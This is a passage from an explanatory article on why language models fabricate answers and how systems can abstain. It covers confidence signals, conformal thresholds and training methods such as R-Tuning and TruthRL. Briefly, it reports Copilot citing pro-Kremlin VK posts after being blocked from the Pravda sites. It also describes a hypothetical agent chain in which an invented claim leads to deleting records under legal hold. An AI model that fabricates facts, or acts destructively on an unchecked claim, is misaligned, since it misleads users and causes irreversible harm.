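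Questions can also presuppose an answer. Kev Breen of the cybersecurity company Immersive Labs tells IT Pro that "Tell me when this happened" is more likely to produce a false statement than "Tell me if this has ever happened". He gives no measurements, but a NewsGuard audit of the French chatbot Le Chat compared question styles, and Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* gives error rates of about 10% for neutral prompts, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malicious ones.

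With ten claims, the difference between neutral and leading prompts is about five answers from one chatbot, so its size is very uncertain. The six chatbots that corrected the premise about the monastery show that a leading question doesn't force a false answer. A required date field is stricter, because it leaves no room for an objection.

### Restricting the subject

A chatbot that declines every question about a subject can't give fabricated or correct answers on it, and may fabricate just as often about everything else. The restriction raises the average accuracy of the chatbot's answers only if it was less accurate on the banned subject than on others.

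Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 20 of them about current news, and gets 10 of the news questions and 16 of the others wrong. Its error rate is 26%. Banning news answers lowers the rate to 20%, or 16 errors in 80 answers, but also removes 10 correct answers. If the model had got only 4 of the news questions wrong, the ban would have removed 16 correct answers and left the error rate unchanged at 20%.

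The closest thing to a test is the period when chatbots avoided the news. NewsGuard reports that in the earlier audits they declined prompts about many news-related topics. In August 2024 they still repeated a falsehood in 26% of the answers they gave, so they didn't reliably decline the questions they would get wrong. The test wasn't controlled, because the auditors couldn't switch the restrictions on and off in the same chatbot. All the prompts also concerned false claims in the news, so the audits don't measure how the restrictions affected fabrication on other subjects.

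In the NPR test, Google's search engine showed an AI summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half. Bing was also less accurate when it did answer. Its summaries mostly failed to debunk the false claim, while Google's debunked it most of the time. Subject restrictions may not be the reason Bing showed fewer summaries, since NPR notes that the companies disclose little about when summaries appear. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced a summary. This removes those errors, but summaries can still be wrong for questions that nobody has reported.

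Some subjects seem riskier than others. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Talbot and Olson describe the same problem during the war between Israel and Iran, when false claims spread before accurate reporting was available. Temporarily limiting output about breaking news might therefore prevent some errors. But the quality of the evidence is a better criterion than the subject, which is only a rough guide to it.

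Another approach is to train smaller models on more focused data about a narrow subject, as Mark Swinson of the software company Red Hat recommends in IT Pro. This may help if the data repeat the relevant facts often enough for the model to learn them. However, a narrow subject does not prevent fabrication by itself. Air Canada's chatbot only served airline customers, and it still gave one of them a false refund policy.

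### Content rules

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests and use filters to block disallowed text. Most fabrications contain little that these measures target. A wrong birthday for a stranger or a false meaning for PGGB, for example, isn't harmful in itself and looks just like a correct answer. A rule against false statements would cover them, but the system would first have to detect that they are false.

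Rules about sources or procedures have the same weakness. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in March 2025. According to The Decoder, it then cited the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK. China's guide for IBM describes a hypothetical case in which one AI agent invents the claim that a storage folder has had no activity for 90 days. A second agent recommends deleting the folder. A third follows its rule and checks that the request came through the proper workflow, but it doesn't check the claim, and it deletes the only copy of records under legal hold.

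Content rules can reduce the number of falsehoods in NewsGuard's audits, because a third of the prompts are designed to elicit misinformation. Some prompts in the Le Chat audit asked for a social media post making a false claim. A chatbot that writes such a post has followed a harmful instruction, but may not have made a factual mistake of its own. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but scoring them together with neutral questions makes the result harder to use as a measure of fabrication.

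A proper test of safety training would take two copies of one model, give safety training to only one, and compare their wrong answers and abstentions on harmless factual questions. The evidence so far is less direct. Naboulsi found that fake citations became much more common over post-training as a whole, which suggests that making a model into a well-behaved assistant doesn't stop it from fabricating. But post-training changes many things besides safety, so the rise can't be attributed to safety training.

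Safety training could still affect fabrication indirectly, since safety refusals and abstentions partly share internal mechanisms. If stronger safety training makes a model decline more questions of every kind, it will give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A lower error rate would then not be evidence that the model had become better at recognising what it doesn't know.

The popular claim therefore holds best for the option to decline. A model that lacks an answer and cannot decline has to produce something else, and a strict output format can remove that option. Bans on subjects and harmful content prevent fabrication mainly where they happen to cover questions the model would get wrong. Definable also recommends "clear probabilistic thresholds", which are more promising limits because they depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

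## How can a system decide when to abstain?

A system should answer only if the chance of being right is worth the risk of being wrong. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems decades before ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score for answering is

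p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if this expression is above zero, which means

p > L/(1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. The threshold for answering is then a 75% chance of being right. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the system should answer. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and at 30% it is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the system should abstain in both cases. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for a penalty of 9, and zero if errors carry no penalty.

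The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. If a system assigns 90% confidence to each answer in a set but only 60% of them are right, then with L = 3 its estimated gain is 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses 0.6. Four leading models had this problem in Kalai and colleagues' tests, where they all scored lower with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points than if they had always abstained.

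### The trade-off between errors and coverage

Some developers would rather set a limit on errors than assign a penalty to each one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that this leads to the same kind of rule. Whether the goal is the best average score, the highest coverage within a limit on errors, or the fewest errors at a given coverage, the best strategy is to answer the questions with the lowest risk of error and abstain on the rest. If several questions tie at the cut-off, the system may have to answer a random share of them.

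A confidence score can therefore be useful without being calibrated. As long as it ranks questions correctly, a developer can find a good cut-off by trying the system on questions with known answers. Calibration matters when the cut-off comes straight from Chow's formula.

Researchers usually plot the trade-off as a risk–coverage curve. It shows how selective risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, changes with coverage. The table traces such a curve for five invented questions, on which a calibrated system has confidences of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%:

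| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected selective risk | Total expected score (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident one | 20% | 5.0% | 0.8 |
| Top two | 40% | 7.5% | 1.4 |
| Top three | 60% | 11.7% | 1.6 |
| Top four | 80% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| All five | 100% | 29.0% | −0.8 |

The score peaks at three answers because the fourth falls below the 75% threshold. A system that abstained at random would also make fewer errors, but its selective risk would average 29% at any coverage.

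Comparing systems with different coverage can be misleading. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the bolder one, but it answers far fewer correctly (4.95% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair test compares them at the same coverage, or averages the risk over all coverage levels.

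### Token probabilities

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer, since it requires no further calls to the model. But this probability depends on the wording as well as the content. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, yet the model splits the probability among them. The probability of a whole answer also shrinks with each extra token, so developers often average over the tokens instead. Even so, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues warn in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that token probabilities become less informative as answers get longer.

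Fluent fabrications can also have high token probabilities. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) examined a related measure, the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Low entropy did not distinguish confidence about real things from confidence about invented ones. On questions about citations, entropy even tended to be lower for invented things than for real ones, and the paper concludes that software has to look up the reference. Huang and colleagues found that post-training makes such confident errors more common.

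### Asking the model

A developer can ask the model how confident it is, but the figure it gives is often too high. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, at a time when every reported accuracy on that test was below 30%.

A method called P(True) avoids asking for a number. Software shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the logits of the tokens "True" and "False". If z is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", then

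P(True) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A difference of z = 2 gives 88%. If such answers are right less often than that, a developer can replace z with αz + β and fit α and β to questions with known answers. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, for example, the same answer would get 62%.

The benefit of this kind of self-check varies a lot. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared it with average token probabilities on two multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, self-checking reduced Qwen-7B's selective risk at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. If the developer allowed 10% of the answers to be wrong, the model could answer 46% of the questions with self-checking, compared with 1% using average token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, self-checking reduced selective risk at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summing token log-probabilities instead of averaging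 them did better, at 37.5%.

Training a separate checker can help too. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-14B fixed and trained a checker to predict whether its answers were right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions. They compared the checker with the original model's calibrated P(True) at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the checker raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

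The result did not fully carry over to NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. The selector still did better than P(True) there, but worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it only on TriviaQA, so its confidence was probably too high on the new questions. Their grading also required an exact match with a listed answer, which can mark correct answers as wrong.

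### Agreement and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked the same question again, like the chatbot that gave three titles for Kalai's dissertation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore generate ten extra answers and count how many agree with the main one. Because two answers can agree in different words, they ask the model whether the answers match. They include the question in that prompt, since "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies to a request for any European capital.

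Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. The model generates several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
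3. Software adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of meaning c.

If the token probabilities are not available, P(c) can be the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model names the capital of France ten times, with "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" twice. There is only one meaning, so the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Now suppose it gives a stranger's birthday as 5 March five times, 9 June three times and 2 October twice. The semantic entropy is

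−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

Entropy computed from the exact wording would be 1.03 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish the known fact from the guess. If all ten birthdays differed, the semantic entropy would reach its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old, but semantic entropy also did better than token probabilities in a newer comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They used each measure to withhold the same number of answers from three newer models on three datasets. On average, 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% for token probabilities.

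The grouping can go wrong. When asked for the launch date of a television service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a probable fabrication.

Long answers take more work to check because they contain many claims. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used software to split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer, then had GPT-4 answer those questions again. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, although the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

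Semantic entropy is also too coarse for a very cautious system. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) found that no threshold reduced the share of questions answered to a low target, probably because many questions tie at an entropy of zero. The researchers then replaced the passage that contained the answer to each question with one that didn't. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, a rule based on semantic entropy still answered most of these questions, while one based on an ensemble of models answered only 3.6–7.6%.

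### Probes of internal states

Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether a model's answer is right, similar to the probe Liu and colleagues used to recognise unsolvable problems. They need access to the model's internal activity and a set of answers labelled right or wrong, but once trained, the probe adds very little computation per question. The abstention policy that Nguyen and colleagues built on the commit-abstain circuit works in a similar way.

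Recent evidence is more favorable to probes than early evidence was. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe had an average AUROC of only 0.687, and it did worse on datasets it hadn't been trained on. More recent probes have usually matched or beaten semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.77–0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy. The early probe was simple, using only the model's final internal state and 400 training examples per dataset, so its results probably understate what probes can do.

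Probes may also hold up better when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer more accurately with a right-or-wrong reward. In Llama 3.1 8B, this training often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at detecting errors. A probe stayed about as good as before, but only because the researchers retrained it on the new model.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

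Agreement among sampled answers is evidence of truth only if wrong answers vary. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, as do ten identical right ones, so no entropy threshold can separate them, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if the main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They then tested how well each signal separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are average AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

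| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy goes from one of the best signals to slightly worse than guessing when the errors are ones that, by definition, don't vary across samples. Its score can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little.

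The problem may grow as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Checking whether a model's answers agree can therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on that model's internal activity, and combined its score with that of the original model's probe. When a 70-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the checker's probe alone did almost as well as the combination (0.874 against 0.879). Part of the gain may therefore come from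 using a better model, in which case a developer could have that model answer the question instead.

Rewording the question could expose some of these errors too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. It calls the persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that term for errors that change from one sample to the next. A detector's success rate on "confabulations" can therefore describe nearly opposite problems, depending on which definition is used.

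### Conformal abstention

None of these signals comes with a natural cut-off. Conformal abstention is a way of choosing one so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit α. The developer needs a calibration set of n questions with known answers, and any confidence score. For each possible threshold, let k be the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

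(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 10, so the developer can lower the threshold as long as the system answers no more than 9 questions wrongly. The added 1 allows for a possible error on the next question.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most α. The proof makes no assumptions about how good the confidence score is, so even a useless score would satisfy the limit, but only by making the system abstain on nearly everything.

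The guarantee limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answered 10% of questions and got half of those wrong would meet the limit, but a user who saw only its answers would find it unreliable. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is harder to control in this way because the proof relies on a quantity that never rises with the threshold. Raising the threshold can never add wrong answers, but it can increase their share if it removes mostly right ones.

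The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. For a single set of 199 questions, the simplest bound in the paper guarantees with 95% probability that the error rate is below about 13%. With 10,000 questions, that figure falls to about 6%.

The method also assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same source. A threshold set on trivia has no guarantee on legal questions, and one set on last year's questions may fail this year. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* warns that ordinary thresholds have the same limitation and advises developers to recalibrate for each domain.

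Even with the right mix of questions, an average error rate can hide a high error rate on one subject. If 90% of questions are about films and 10% are about law, error rates of 1% on films and 41% on law average 5%. Methods such as the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) are designed to control the risk within separate groups.

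In experiments with Google's Gemini Pro, conformal abstention kept errors within the limit. Scores based on agreement and on token probabilities did about equally well on short trivia answers, but on a dataset with longer answers, the agreement score led to fewer abstentions.

### An instruction or an external gate?

A developer can prompt the model to abstain when it lacks evidence, or use separate software to block doubtful answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared the two methods and their combination on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

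The gate combines three scores between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three answers, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rewording of it, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

is above 0.55. The test had 50 questions, ten of each of five types. Only one type was answerable. In the others, the text lacked the answer, contained conflicting answers or covered only a related topic, or the prompt pressed the model to answer confidently without evidence. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, or gave a wrong answer:

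| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate did worst on conflicting evidence, where the two GPT-4o models still gave an answer 70% of the time. They picked one of the two sources and stuck to it, so their answers agreed with each other and with part of the text. Self-consistent errors can therefore pass even a gate that also checks the source. An answer with A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, has a score of 0.54 and narrowly passes.

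Hintsanen concludes that neither method is enough alone, but the evidence is weak. For the two better models, the combination did no better than the instruction. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the difference between 6% and 4% is one question. The instruction made the two better models decline one answerable question each. The gate alone avoided this error, but the combination repeated it. Since abstaining was correct for 40 of the 50 questions, a system that always abstained would have been 80% accurate by the study's measure, about the same as the gate alone (76–82%).

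A further test gives stronger support for using a gate with weak models. On 100 questions with no supporting text, the instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain only 62% of the time, while the gate blocked every answer. But without supporting text C is always zero, which pushes the score towards blocking. The test also counted every answer as an error, even a correct one. The gate could easily block a correct answer given from memory, such as the capital of France.

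A modern model that follows instructions well may not need this gate, which takes about 22 calls to the model per question. But external selection also lets the developer move the threshold at any time, while an instruction or a trained habit is harder to adjust. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

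### Speech and image models

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, has an early example of an abstention rule. For each stretch of audio, the model estimates the probability that nobody is speaking. By default, the software discards the text if this probability is above 60% and the average log-probability of the text's tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Because both conditions must hold, an invented sentence can get through even when the model estimates a 90% probability that nobody is speaking, if the sentence's tokens are likely enough.

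In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the transcripts they tested contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% included harmful content such as violence or false claims about people. The problem was more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, whose recordings contain longer pauses. The study tested the 2023 version of Whisper, so these rates may not apply to current speech systems.

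Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step, can blend features that never occur together in their training images. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Sumukh Aithal and colleagues, 2024) describes this in a model trained on simple pictures that contained each shape at most once. The model sometimes drew the same shape twice, and when it did, its prediction of the finished image tended to fluctuate more during the last steps. Discarding images with large fluctuations removed over 95% of the impossible pictures in the paper's artificial datasets and kept 96% of the others.

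This filter flags images unlike anything in the training data, whether or not they are false. It would probably have missed the false second track on the Glenfinnan Viaduct, because plenty of real viaducts have two tracks.

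## Can a model be trained to say it does not know?

Developers can train a model to abstain instead of filtering its answers from outside. The model then needs no extra calls for each question. This training is difficult because the questions a model should decline depend on what it has learned, which differs between models and changes during training.

### Rewriting the training answers

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a supervised method that later studies have built on:

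1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Split the questions by whether the model answers correctly.
3. Rewrite the target answers for the questions it gets wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

For example, if the model gets France's capital right but a stranger's birthday wrong, the target stays "Paris" for the first question and becomes "I don't know" for the second. This replacement was only a variant in the original paper. By default, the researchers kept the correct answer as the target and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. The default method still trains the model on facts it lacks, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful when training went on for long.

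The method can also work without an answer key. Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked a model each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. In eight of twelve comparisons, models trained on these labels were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than models trained with the original method.

After R-Tuning, three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined to answer 87% to 99% of questions with false premises, made-up concepts or no known answer, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But every question in this test was unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

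### Labels that don't fit the model

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether one model's labels work for another. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each trivia question ten times and counted the answer as known only if all ten attempts were right. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels, and separately on labels made from the answers of two other models:

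| Source of the labels | Right | Declined, not known | Declined, though known | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers add the first two columns to get a "truthful rate", which was 74.8% with the model's own labels, 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. A model that declined every question would have scored 55.0%.

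Mismatched labels may not explain the whole drop, because the other models' training sets also contained more "I don't know" targets. Kang and colleagues changed only which questions were paired with "I don't know", so their experiment is cleaner evidence that the labels have to match what the model knows.

Labels can also go out of date for the model that produced them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. This raised its probability of the right option on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where that probability had been below one half. In a fixed training set, those questions would still be labelled as ones to decline.

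The 69% includes rises too small to change the model's answer. On open-ended trivia, the model improved on only 12% to 23% of the questions it had mostly got wrong, depending on the amount of fine-tuning, so outdated labels are probably a smaller problem there.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels, because it scores the answers the model gives at that point in training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the same three-way reward as Gao and colleagues, in which an abstention earns more than an error. Their algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

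advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention. A binary reward gives −1 to everything except the right answer, so the two rewards lead to these advantages:

| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
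|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under the three-way reward, the group average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the abstention's advantage is 0.25/0.83, or 0.30. Under the binary reward, the abstention scores the same as the wrong answers, so training discourages it.

Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in any group with at least one right answer, but their formula penalises it only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The three-way reward therefore favours abstaining when the model is wrong more often than right, which matches the 50% threshold that Chow's rule gives for a penalty of 1.

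They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with these results when the model had no documents to consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by nearly two-thirds and right answers by only 1.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell more, from 30.6% to 24.9%, but its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%. When the researchers gave Llama retrieved documents, training reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

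They also tried rewarding abstention with a full point on questions that the model had failed 256 times before training. This did slightly worse than the simple three-way reward. They blame the list of failed questions, which doesn't change as the model learns.

### How much an abstention should earn

The reward for abstaining determines how sure a model has to be before answering pays off. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, a model with probability p of being right gains by abstaining when

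p < (1 + r)/2

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r for two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B. They used medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know". Each result below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| r | Break-even probability | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
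| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The incentives explain much of this. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining, r, is −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, a model that always abstains scores 0.3 points per question. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions, so answering everything would have scored −0.06. Qwen was right on 67.5%, which would have scored 0.35, so always abstaining would have lowered its score.

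Incentives don't fully explain why models guess instead of abstaining. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues gave 0.5 points for abstaining, but their Llama model abstained on only 34% of questions, although always abstaining would have scored almost as much. They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it led to the best score in their tests. But that score also counts abstentions as 0, which favours a model trained with the same value.

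Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points may be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. Fine-tuning it first on examples that included "I don't know" solved this problem but had side effects, which are described below.

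### Training the stated confidence

A developer can instead train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and choose the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average and one of 80% earns 0.32. The model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, since that has the largest p².

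Without the first c in the formula, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

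On six other datasets, the gap was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with the right-or-wrong reward and 40 before training. Despite this large improvement, a 75% threshold would still be unreliable on such questions. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers, for a total of more than 100%.

A separate confidence classifier, trained on the answers of the right-or-wrong model, did nearly as well as RLCR on the six datasets, with a gap of 24 points. In a mathematics version of the experiment, both methods had a gap of 10 points, and the classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR's main advantages are that it needs only one model and separates right from wrong answers better on unfamiliar factual questions.

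### Transfer to new questions

The three-way reward transferred well to other factual questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but the Llama model also gave fewer wrong answers on three other datasets. Without documents, its rate of wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% on Natural Questions, from 53.9% to 18.9% on HotpotQA and from 64.7% to 16.0% on MuSiQue. Its rate of right answers fell by at most 2.3 points.

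Transfer to mathematics depended heavily on the training method. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the original model answered 83.0% correctly. After training with the three-way reward, it answered 84.6% correctly and abstained on 2.7%. After R-Tuning instead, it abstained on 91.3% and answered only 2.4% correctly.

R-Tuning's "I don't know" targets may not be the only reason the model abstains on GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions caused no abstentions but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 16.3%, probably because it taught the model to give short answers without working through the problem. A model that can no longer solve most of the problems should decline many of them.

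Earlier evidence of transfer is weaker. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. But when they trained on some subjects and tested on others, R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning in only four of six cases. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions and report a truthful rate of 69.9% on Natural Questions, up from 61.5% with a prompt alone but below the 75.4% that a model would have scored by declining every question.

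### Abstention after further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular task, and this can undo its training to abstain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA and found that the model became much less likely to abstain on questions with false premises. Another 60 training updates on "I don't know" examples restored much of its tendency to abstain.

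Such a quick recovery suggests that the model could still recognise unanswerable questions, but 60 updates might also be enough to teach a new habit. Linear probes provide better evidence. Probes trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning seems to have left the model able to recognise unanswerable questions but less able to use that signal when it responds.

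Their repair takes advantage of this by finding neurons that matter for abstention but little for the new task. It takes those that fine-tuning changed most and restores their earlier values, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. This requires 256 examples and about four minutes, and accuracy on the new task stays at about 30%. The researchers estimate, however, that it recovers only about a third of what was lost.

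Preventing the damage that fine-tuning does may be easier than repairing it afterward. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that adjusting the learning rate to the loss greatly reduced the damage to Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TruthfulQA. However, that experiment measured truthfulness, not abstention.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

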